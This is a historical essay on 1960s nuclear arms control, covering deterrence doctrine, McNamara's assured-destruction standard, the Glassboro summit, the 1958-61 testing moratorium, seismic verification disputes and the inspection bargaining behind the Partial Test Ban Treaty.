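# The nuclear arms control treaties of the 1960s: how they were negotiated, how far they were observed, and what they show about possible AI agreements

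## Mutual deterrence and what arms control was meant to do

In arms control, rivals agree to limit weapons or their use while remaining rivals. Disarmament, by contrast, abolishes the weapons. Between 1958 and 1971 the nuclear powers made a series of arms control agreements, beginning with an informal pause in nuclear testing. The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) of 1963, which many American sources call the Limited Test Ban Treaty, bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most of the world's states renounce nuclear weapons, and five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) accept duties in return. Other agreements set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and barred nuclear weapons from Antarctica, Earth orbit, Latin America and the seabed.

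The arms race that led to these agreements began in July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union followed in August 1949, Britain in 1952 and France in February 1960. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had also developed hydrogen bombs, with yields in the megatons (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT, nearly seventy times the Hiroshima bomb). The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, according to declassified US government figures. Independent estimates put the Soviet stockpile at a handful in 1950 and about 1,600 in 1960.

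Missiles then cut the warning time. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. An ICBM travels between the two countries in about half an hour, while a bomber takes many hours. A "missile gap" in Moscow's favour became an issue in the American election of 1960. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense the following January, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he had not understood at the time that the air force and the Central Intelligence Agency had drawn up rival estimates of the balance. The United States turned out to be ahead.

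### First strike, second strike and defence

Deterrence is the prevention of attack by the threat of punishment. A nuclear first strike is a surprise attack on the other side's missiles, bombers and submarines before they can leave the ground or the harbour. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with whatever survives. McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, used "first-strike capability" to mean the power to eliminate the other side's means of retaliating, not merely the ability to shoot first, which any nuclear power has.

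Deterrence therefore depends on the force that would survive an attack, which may be much smaller than the peacetime force. A thousand bombers on a few crowded airfields could all be destroyed in the first hour of a war. They would also invite attack, since the enemy could remove the whole threat at once. In a crisis, their owner is under pressure to launch them before they are lost, and the enemy, expecting this, has a reason to strike even earlier. This could start a war that neither side wants. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made the vulnerability of American bombers famous in a 1959 article, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, and the economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of this mutual fear soon afterwards.

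A nuclear force that can survive an attack reduces the pressure on both governments to act quickly. If missiles are in submarines at sea, or in hardened silos spaced so that each needs its own warhead to destroy it, an attacker gains little by striking early and the defender can wait until it is sure what has happened. Each side therefore has an interest in the safety of the other's missiles. The 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* observed that the Soviet government seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans saw Soviet ones. McNamara interpreted the Soviet deployment of small new SS-11 missiles in dispersed hard silos as an effort to protect the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, and he wanted American planning to allow for that.

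Counterintuitively, a missile defence is most useful to the side that attacks first. Suppose, for illustration, that two sides have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and one also has an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that can shoot down 150 warheads. Against a full attack by 1,000 missiles, the system hardly matters. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 800 of the enemy's missiles on the ground, only 200 are left to retaliate, and the system can stop all but 50 of them. The other side cannot know its rival's intentions, so it will want more missiles to be sure of getting through the defence.

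Penetrating a missile defence was also cheaper than building one. In the 1966 draft, McNamara estimated that a very extensive Soviet ABM system would cost the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. He thought the United States could keep its ability to retaliate with the new Poseidon submarine missile, at $3.2 billion over a five-year programme, and with decoys and other "penetration aids" for its land-based Minuteman missiles, at $214 million. By his estimates, the defence would cost roughly seven times as much as the offence needed to counter it. McNamara was resisting his own army's request for a missile defence, so his estimate was not disinterested, but Soviet planners could make the same calculation about an American system.

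### Assured destruction as a planning standard

None of this settles how large the surviving force has to be. McNamara addressed that question in December 1964 in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a memorandum for President Lyndon Johnson. He defined "assured destruction" as the capability to destroy both the Soviet Union and China as viable societies, even after a well-executed surprise attack on American forces. He judged that killing a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough, but conceded that nobody could answer the question precisely.

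The industrial share later fell. In their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had both worked in McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, gave the standard as 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. In a passage reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the book, they described it as a judgement by the Secretary of Defense that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

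McNamara's 1964 memorandum contains a table of the effects of different numbers of delivered warheads. The table assumes one-megaton weapons aimed at cities to kill as many people as possible, a population of 240 million and little shelter from fallout. The right-hand column here is calculated from the memorandum's figures.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed | Extra share of population killed per additional 100 warheads |
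|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 11 points |
| 200 | 19% | 65% | 8 points |
| 400 | 28% | 74% | 4.5 points |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | 2.75 points |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% | 1.5 points |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% | 1 point |

The curve flattens because each additional warhead would hit a smaller town. The hundred largest Soviet cities held about a quarter of the population and nearly two-thirds of industrial capacity, and beyond about 850 warheads the planners were aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Killing a quarter of the population would have taken somewhere between 200 and 400 warheads, close to the point where adding more warheads did much less additional damage. The shape of the curve may well have influenced the standard at least as much as any theory of what Soviet leaders would find intolerable.

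In practice, McNamara used assured destruction to turn down the armed services' requests for larger forces. Once the force met the standard, he wrote, any further increase had to be justified by how much it would limit damage to the United States, and he saw diminishing returns there too. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) puts the services' proposals at $50.5 billion over five years and his own at $27.3 billion. Later critics often mistook assured destruction for a war plan. In 1964 he argued that if deterrence failed, firing everything at Soviet cities would be a poor use of the force, and that some of it should be used against Soviet weapons that had not yet been launched.

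The standard so far measures only what the United States could do. Mutual assured destruction means that each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other's society even after absorbing a first strike. McNamara saw this symmetry early, telling Johnson that the American problem of limiting damage was the Soviet problem of assured destruction, and vice versa. He estimated that 100 Soviet warheads of ten megatons each would kill 88 million Americans, 42 per cent of the population.

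Donald Brennan, a Hudson Institute strategist who favoured missile defence, later coined the acronym MAD as a criticism. He thought it perverse for a government to treat the exposure of its own citizens as a goal. The acronym became associated with McNamara, "unfairly" according to the encyclopedia essay *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Brennan's criticism applies somewhat to the people who later recommended preserving that exposure by treaty, but less to the planning standard, which was a rule for deciding when to stop buying missiles.

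### Three aims and a payoff table

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote the classic account of arms control, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, make it less destructive if it comes, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. They left open whether this meant fewer weapons. Replacing vulnerable bombers with a larger number of safe missiles might count as arms control if it made a surprise attack pointless.

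These aims can conflict. Hardened silos make war less likely but are expensive. A missile defence might save lives in a war but also make war more likely, and it costs even more. People who shared Schelling and Halperin's definition therefore still disagreed about nearly every weapon.

But both governments may build a system even if they agree that they would be better off if neither did. The table ranks the outcomes for each side from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first in each cell.

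| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by arming whether the Soviet Union holds back (4 against 3) or arms (2 against 1). The same is true for the Soviet Union, so both arm and each ends up with 2 when each could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory, and it has no good solution when each side makes a single, secret, irrevocable choice.

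States face this choice repeatedly, so they can watch each other and respond. If the ranks are treated as yearly payoffs, and each government values a year at a fraction *d* of the year before it, a cheat gets 4 a year for *L* years, until the other side notices and arms, and after that both get 2. The cheat's average payoff, weighted for time, is 4 − 2*d*^*L*, against 3 for keeping the bargain. Restraint is therefore the better choice when *d*^*L* is greater than one half. With *d* at 0.9, that holds if cheating is discovered within six years, but not if it takes seven. Nobody knows the true values, and the threshold changes with them, but monitoring favors restraint by shortening *L*. Monitoring is not enough by itself, because the calculation assumes that the injured party will act on what it learns.

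A secure second-strike force changes the payoffs. If 400 delivered warheads are enough to deter, a hundred secret missiles gain the cheat very little and do not leave the honest side helpless. Each government may then prefer mutual restraint to arming alone. But each may still arm for fear that the other will, so monitoring is needed to reassure both sides. The most direct link between deterrence and arms control is that a power confident in its ability to retaliate can tolerate an imperfectly enforced treaty.

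*Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreed terms. *National technical means* are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites, seismometers and air sampling, which need no access to the other's territory. *On-site inspection* is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where a violation is suspected or where a state has declared material. What a state can check strongly influences what it will agree to limit. In *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the 2010 New START treaty, explains that the later strategic treaties concentrate on missiles and launchers because satellites can see and count them. Stored warheads are harder to check because neither Washington nor Moscow has been willing to let foreign inspectors into its sensitive warhead facilities.

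A *withdrawal clause* lets a party leave a treaty, after giving notice, if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The clause lets a party respond lawfully to another's cheating, and the notice period gives the other parties some warning that the bargain is about to end.

### The argument at Glassboro

In June 1967 McNamara made the case against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. The Soviet Union was building what American intelligence took to be an ABM system around Moscow, and Johnson wanted talks before he had to decide whether to build an American one.

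Kosygin had already heard the argument that February, when the British Prime Minister, Harold Wilson, and his Foreign Secretary, George Brown, raised it with him in London, and he disliked it. The Department of State's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) preserves notes that an American official took from the British record. Kosygin called the reasoning "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said he fully understood that defences on one side stimulated new offensive weapons on the other. But he argued that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would be neutralised, and that if they all gave up defences, they would spend the money on attack. He wanted a programme for renouncing nuclear weapons altogether.

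Kosygin was in New York for the United Nations debate on the Six-Day War, and the two governments chose Glassboro State College in New Jersey, near the midpoint between New York and Washington, only a day before the summit began. The leaders held private talks on 23 and 25 June and had lunch with their delegations on both days, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the summit. McNamara made his case at lunch. The National Security Archive (2021), which describes him deploring the "insane road" that both countries were following, dates this to the 25th, but the summary by Benjamin Read, executive secretary of the State Department, dates it to the 23rd.

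Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* records that McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin understood him to be proposing to stop defensive weapons and leave offensive ones unrestricted, and asked what mankind could hope to gain from that. He said he would agree if the Americans would consider the entire complex of offensive and defensive arms. McNamara replied that this was what he was proposing. Johnson repeated the point in the afternoon, and Kosygin answered that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

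Two days later, Johnson raised the subject again over lunch. He asked Kosygin twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but got neither a time nor a place. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin replied that talk of cutting military budgets was academic while the United States was spending more than $20 billion on the war in Vietnam. He offered to bring a delegation of experts from Moscow if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but saw no real possibilities until there was movement on Vietnam and the Middle East.

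Gottemoeller describes the Soviet leaders as baffled, and thinks this was doubtless the first time the party leadership had heard in detail how offence and defence interact. The London notes are evidence against that, because Kosygin had described the interaction himself four months earlier. He rejected the conclusion McNamara drew from it. The setting also made the discussion harder. In August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told his American counterpart, Llewellyn Thompson, that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately, because the large audience had inhibited him. According to Thompson's letter (National Security Archive, 1967), the lunch also broke up before McNamara had finished. Dobrynin hinted at a long debate inside the Soviet government, in which the military could raise technical objections that a diplomat could not answer. Moscow eventually changed its position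 and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

### Whether mutual deterrence produced the treaties

Mutual deterrence explains the 1972 agreements fairly well, but the dates make it a weaker explanation for those of the 1960s. In the usual account, the superpowers recognised that each could destroy the other, saw that further competition was futile and dangerous, and wrote treaties to stabilise the balance. But when Kosygin dismissed McNamara's reasoning at Glassboro, the PTBT was four years old and the two powers had already made the main compromise behind the NPT. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) dates that compromise to the second half of 1966. Kosygin may well have accepted deterrence in general and objected only to giving up defences. Still, the Soviet Union signed the PTBT and settled the core of the NPT without sharing the doctrine that supposedly explains them.

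The balance was also uneven. McNamara (1963) told the NATO allies that the United States had about 2,400 strategic warheads it could launch within the warning time of a surprise attack. In mid-1965, the Department of Defense counted 854 ICBM launchers for the United States and 224 for the Soviet Union, and 464 submarine-launched missiles for the United States and 120–140 for the Soviet Union. Most of the Soviet submarines had to surface to fire, and their missiles had a range of 300 miles.

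A large lead does not by itself refute the deterrence explanation, because a country can be far ahead and still be unable to protect itself from retaliation. Cameron, a historian of arms control, finds that Kennedy had realised by the time of the test ban that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. McNamara's 1966 draft projects that in 1971, after an American pre-emptive strike, the Soviet Union could still kill 28 per cent of Americans, a larger share than he required American forces to be able to kill of the Soviet population. Fear of nuclear war was certainly at work in 1963, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had sharpened it. But the record does not show that the two governments regarded their forces as equal or set out to keep them so.

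Other motives, including fallout and cost, also mattered a good deal. Concern about fallout had nothing to do with the strategic balance. Gottemoeller notes that strontium-90 from atmospheric tests was getting into children's milk, which made a test ban popular in the United States and abroad. Cost was more relevant to missile defence than to testing. The army's plan for the Nike-X system called for an investment of $15.7 billion. At Glassboro the two leaders compared their budget troubles, and Kosygin complained of the many people who came to him for money and went away feeling misunderstood.

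The spread of nuclear weapons mattered more, and it is near the centre of Cameron's account. McNamara thought that as many as seven countries besides West Germany might soon acquire them: China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. Each new arsenal would weaken both superpowers' influence and add the risk of a regional war that might draw them in. In Cameron's reading, the treaties served to prevent war by containing such challenges to the two powers' dominance. That purpose falls well within Schelling and Halperin's first aim, though the treaties pursued it by means other than the balance of missiles.

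West Germany was the hardest case, because Moscow feared a German bomb and Washington could not risk alienating an ally. A ban on atmospheric tests made it much harder for any non-nuclear signatory to develop a weapon, without singling out West Germany. The Kennedy administration then had to persuade its allies and the Senate that it was conceding nothing, and it did so without praising mutual vulnerability. McNamara told the Senate that the treaty might widen the American lead, since the United States was better at the underground testing that remained legal. In private he assured the West German Chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that both their countries should go on expanding their forces.

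## The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961: an unwritten promise that failed

The first limit on nuclear testing was a pause from early November 1958 to the end of August 1961, during which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear devices. The pause rested only on their own public statements. They had no common text, and none of them had a right to inspect the others.

### Fallout and the Soviet halt of March 1958

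On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, cite a military analysis that classed about 5,000 square miles as hazardous to human life because of fallout, the radioactive debris of a nuclear explosion. Fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Several of the men became seriously ill and one died. Later that year, debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan.

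The strontium-90 in milk worried people far from any test site, because the body stores it in bone, much as it does calcium. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, denied that testing harmed anyone's health. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer, while the physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of testing, answered that cigarettes shortened lives far more. Both could be right, because a tiny risk to each person adds up across a whole population. An American government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

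On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had finished a very large series of tests nine days earlier, and the Americans were a few weeks from starting theirs. President Dwight Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick. But if the United States went on testing alone, it would take the blame for the fallout. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked his advisers that April whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Eisenhower had wanted a halt for some time, and a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had just advised him that a halt would leave the United States ahead in nearly every class of weapon. Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides first study whether a ban could be policed.

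### The Conference of Experts

Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 and agreed on four ways to detect a nuclear explosion. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, instruments can pick up the pressure wave in air or water, the radio signal, the seismic waves in the ground, and the radioactive debris. Together, these methods work well for tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. The debris from a deep underground test stays below the surface, which leaves only the seismic waves to detect, and earthquakes also produce seismic waves.

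The experts had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake the rock slips, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. A clear downward first movement at any station rules out an explosion. But the first movement from a small event is lost in the background noise. Identifying smaller events takes more stations, closer together, so the argument about the number of control posts was about the smallest test that a ban could cover.

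The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the British delegate, William Penney, found the compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. The final report recommended about 170 posts, which the experts expected to detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. That left 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that might have been bombs, and inspectors would have to visit those sites.

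The report did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when an inspection was necessary. Western experts pointed out that switching a few wires in a seismograph would make a downward movement register as an upward one, so they did not want to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over each inspection. The experts also offered little on detecting tests at very high altitude, and they did not discuss deliberate concealment, an omission that Teller attacked.

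### Three governments' statements

In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations* (1958), issued the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He wanted the talks to open by 31 October. Any extension would depend on a working inspection system and on progress with other arms control measures. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date but criticised the time limit and the conditions. Eisenhower secured British participation by agreeing to share weapon designs.

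All three countries rushed to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union kept testing after it, until 3 November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared on 7 November that these explosions released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off "for the time being". The American promise had lasted a week, and after that American restraint was mostly a matter of policy rather than a promise.

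In August 1959 Eisenhower overruled the Defense Department and the AEC and extended the suspension to the end of the year. The Soviet government answered on 28 August with a more definite pledge, printed in The Press's *Atom Tests* (1959), not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did. On 29 December Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first, and that it would meanwhile continue weapon research and laboratory experiments. The Soviet pledge, which had no end date, therefore still stood in January 1960, when the United States was committed only to giving notice.

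### How the technical consensus came apart

The Geneva experts had known very little about underground explosions. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, told colleagues in December 1959 that the experts had judged the system largely on one underground shot. This was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada in 1957. The United States fired eight more underground shots in October 1958, in the Hardtack II series, but only two gave seismic records good enough to judge the system by.

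In January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviets that, based on the results, the system would identify 90 per cent of events only above about 20 kilotons, rather than 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

The true number was about zero. Richards and Zavales identify three estimates behind Romney's testimony that proved too pessimistic. He put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above at 20,000 a year worldwide, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He thought the Geneva network would be reliable only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but 3 to 3.5 would have been closer. He also underestimated how strong a signal a given bomb would produce. The table applies the formulas that Richards and Zavales quote, where *m* is seismic magnitude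 and *Y* is yield in kilotons.

| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 | Magnitude of a 5-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| American estimate in 1959: *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* | about 19 kilotons | 4.4 |
| Nevada, published 1981: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | about 10 kilotons | 4.5 |
| Main Soviet test site, published 1992: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 2.5 kilotons | 5.0 |

Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. If a five-kiloton Soviet test registers at 5.0 rather than 4.4, about a quarter as many earthquakes have a similar magnitude, before correcting for the other two errors.

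Soviet scientists disputed the American figures. At first they refused to consider the data because the seismometers were not the model specified at Geneva. That was a poor argument, and it probably made their better ones easier to ignore. They objected, for instance, that the Americans had averaged in readings from a "shadow zone" 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves. They were also right to challenge the estimates of how often small earthquakes happened in the Soviet Union. Burr and Montford report that some Air Force scientists had doubts too, but the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

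The theory of concealed testing did at least as much damage. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, argued that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would press on the walls too gently to crush or permanently deform the rock, so the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that if the signal were reduced by a factor of 200, a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one and be virtually undetectable. Eisenhower concluded that underground tests appeared impossible to control.

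When Bethe and Latter presented the theory at Geneva late that year, the Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. They eventually accepted the physics but saw no proof that the method would work in practice. Their doubt was reasonable. By one American estimate, a ten-kiloton test needed a hole of about a million cubic metres, equivalent to a sphere about 124 metres across. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the principle but reduced the seismic signal by less than the theory predicted. In 1962 the United States planned a cavity for a test of only a tenth of a kiloton, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity, and a country evading a treaty would also have had to hide the digging.

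An American panel had proposed remedies as early as March 1959. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* recommends about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions. These measures could make up for poor seismic data, but they did little about the big hole. Seismologists could estimate how often a network would miss a test, but whether a government would dig such a hole to cheat, and how much it would gain, was a political question. Opponents of a ban could always imagine a government more determined to cheat.

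### The threshold proposal and the U-2

If small underground tests could not be policed, a treaty might leave them out. On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests in the atmosphere and under water, tests in space as far out as controls could reach, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union agreed to the threshold on 19 March, provided that the three countries also stopped smaller tests while their scientists worked on better detection. At the end of the month Eisenhower met the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, and accepted a pause of about a year on those smaller tests. The leaders planned to settle the length of the pause and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May.

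On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, deep inside its territory. The US government claimed it was a weather plane until Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive. At the Paris summit later that month, Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the meeting broke up before the leaders could negotiate on testing.

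The U-2 incident, often blamed for the loss of a treaty, may have ended only the chance of one. That July the Soviet delegation offered three inspections a year, while the Americans and British wanted twenty, and later negotiations never closed the gap. Eisenhower had less than a year left in office and could not bind his successor to a moratorium. The incident certainly made it harder to persuade Moscow that inspection was not espionage. Moscow's suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to place "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union.

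### The return to testing

France took no part in the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in Algeria on 13 February 1960, two days after the American threshold proposal, and had tested four times by the end of April 1961. The Soviet delegation at Geneva complained that France was doing research for NATO while its allies negotiated, and warned on 15 May 1961 that the Soviet Union would resume testing if France continued. France did not test again before September.

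By then the superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights in the city, and President John F. Kennedy was building up American forces. On the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet news agency TASS broadcast that the Soviet Union would resume testing. The Office of the Historian notes that American intelligence already knew the announcement was coming. The first explosion followed on 1 September, in the atmosphere, and American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once.

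Kennedy and Macmillan responded on 3 September by proposing a ban on atmospheric tests alone, without inspections. After the third Soviet test, Kennedy (1961) ordered American tests to resume underground, "with no fallout". He told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, that the Soviets had "spit in our eye three times". Khrushchev rejected the proposal on 9 September. The first American test, on 15 September, yielded only 2.6 kilotons, and the United States resumed atmospheric tests in late April 1962.

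Time's *The Atom* counted more than 50 explosions in the Soviet series of autumn 1961. One of them, on 30 October, was the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. Burr and Montford put the combined Soviet and American total for 1961 and 1962 at more than 200. The tallies in general use today list 59 Soviet and 10 American tests in 1961, and 79 Soviet and 96 American tests in 1962. The Geneva talks ended on 29 January 1962 without even a joint communiqué.

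### Whether the Soviet Union broke a commitment

Moscow defended its return to testing mainly by pointing to France's tests. Czechoslovakia argued at the United Nations that the United States and Britain had negotiated while their ally tested, and had done nothing to stop it. On that reading, a Western power had tested, and the condition in the Soviet pledge of August 1959 was met. Moscow could also argue that the United States had little standing to complain, because twenty months earlier it had declared itself free to test. Washington was also moving towards testing. In early August 1961 Kennedy told the National Security Council that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon", although he gave instructions to prepare for tests in 1962 at the earliest.

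The wording of the pledge is a problem for this defence. It refers to the Western powers *resuming* tests, and France had never tested when the Soviet government made it. In the same statement, the Soviet government offered an immediate agreement with "the American and British Governments", which suggests that it had those two powers in mind, and neither had resumed testing. Eisenhower's declaration of December 1959 did not release the Soviet Union either, because the pledge depended on what the Western powers did and not on what they reserved the right to do. The Soviet Union therefore seems to have broken its own public promise, though not an agreement with anyone. It was unclear in 1961 whether such a promise was legally binding. (In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements about ending its atmospheric tests did bind France.) The Soviet government did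 give notice before testing, which was all the United States had still promised to do, but it gave less than two days' notice.

How long the Soviet Union had prepared to resume testing bears on whether it had been negotiating in good faith. In the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (7 September 1961), analysts dated the decision to resume "probably in late July" but thought that contingency work at the test sites had gone on for many months. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Khrushchev told his weapon scientists in July, and only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected. Herbert Scoville, a CIA scientist, estimated that logistical work had been under way since the spring of 1961, a heavy build-up in the Arctic since July, and vigorous design work since 1958, according to a meeting record in *Foreign Relations,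 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

If Scoville was right, the logistical preparations began before the Berlin crisis peaked that summer, so the crisis explains the timing of the tests better than it explains the wish to test. The CIA analysts also saw a growing military need, especially for tests connected with missile defence. They thought Moscow had probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. The preparations do not prove that Khrushchev had already decided to test, and they broke no promise. The design work was the same kind of research that Eisenhower had openly said American laboratories would continue.

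But the preparations gave the Soviet Union a head start. In 1961 Moscow announced its tests and American sensors detected the first one almost immediately, yet the United States still needed nearly eight months to return to atmospheric testing. Its laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case the purchase looked like a plan to break the moratorium. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff made the ability to resume atmospheric tests one of their conditions for supporting the PTBT.

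## Negotiating the Partial Test Ban Treaty

The Geneva talks ended in January 1962 mainly because the three governments could not agree on inspection. The United States and Britain wanted a comprehensive test ban, which would include underground tests, and wanted foreign inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. In November 1961 the Soviet government had withdrawn its offer of three visits a year and proposed that each side rely on its own instruments. In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests and finished a treaty in ten days.

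### The bargaining over numbers

The Western demand for 20 inspections a year came from a rule that inspectors would visit one in five of the tremors that seismologists could not identify. Arthur Dean, Kennedy's chief test ban negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963) that Soviet scientists claimed at most 60 unidentified tremors a year on Soviet territory, which would justify 12 inspections. American scientists expected more, so Washington wanted an extra inspection for every five tremors above 60, up to 20 inspections for 100 tremors.

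Better seismology then led the United States to ask for fewer inspections. By mid-1962 an American research programme, Project VELA, had begun to correct the overestimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that November Dean reduced the demand to between eight and ten inspections. By his own rule, that corresponds to 40 or 50 unidentified events a year. The table lists the offers found in the documents that Burr and Montford collected and in the leaders' letters.

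| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| August 1962 | Some, number left open | None |
| November 1962 to January 1963 | 8 to 10 (Kennedy would have taken 5) | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | Some, number left open | None |

Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections a year in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote that Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four a year would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten, and that he himself had hoped for a matching Soviet move. Khrushchev answered that he thought inspection unnecessary and had offered it only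 to reach an agreement.

According to Dean, Kuznetsov asked him in late October whether the United States could accept two or three inspections, and Dean said "emphatically no". When they met again on 7 November, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that set a maximum of two or three. Dean refused. Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number, and Dean explained that "small" meant something nearer eight to ten.

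Dean wrote this in February 1963, when the Soviet delegation at Geneva was already using the alleged promise against him, so he had a reason to remember it in his own favor. No American record of the October conversation exists, though the interpreter, Alexander Akalovsky, supported his account. The confusion probably started with the word "small". But if Dean's account of November is right, Kuznetsov had heard a clear refusal six weeks before Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy. Khrushchev may not have received an accurate report, or he may have found it easier to present a concession at home as an American idea. James Goodby, who worked on the test ban in Washington, told the oral history archive ADST that Khrushchev had been "burned" by the affair.

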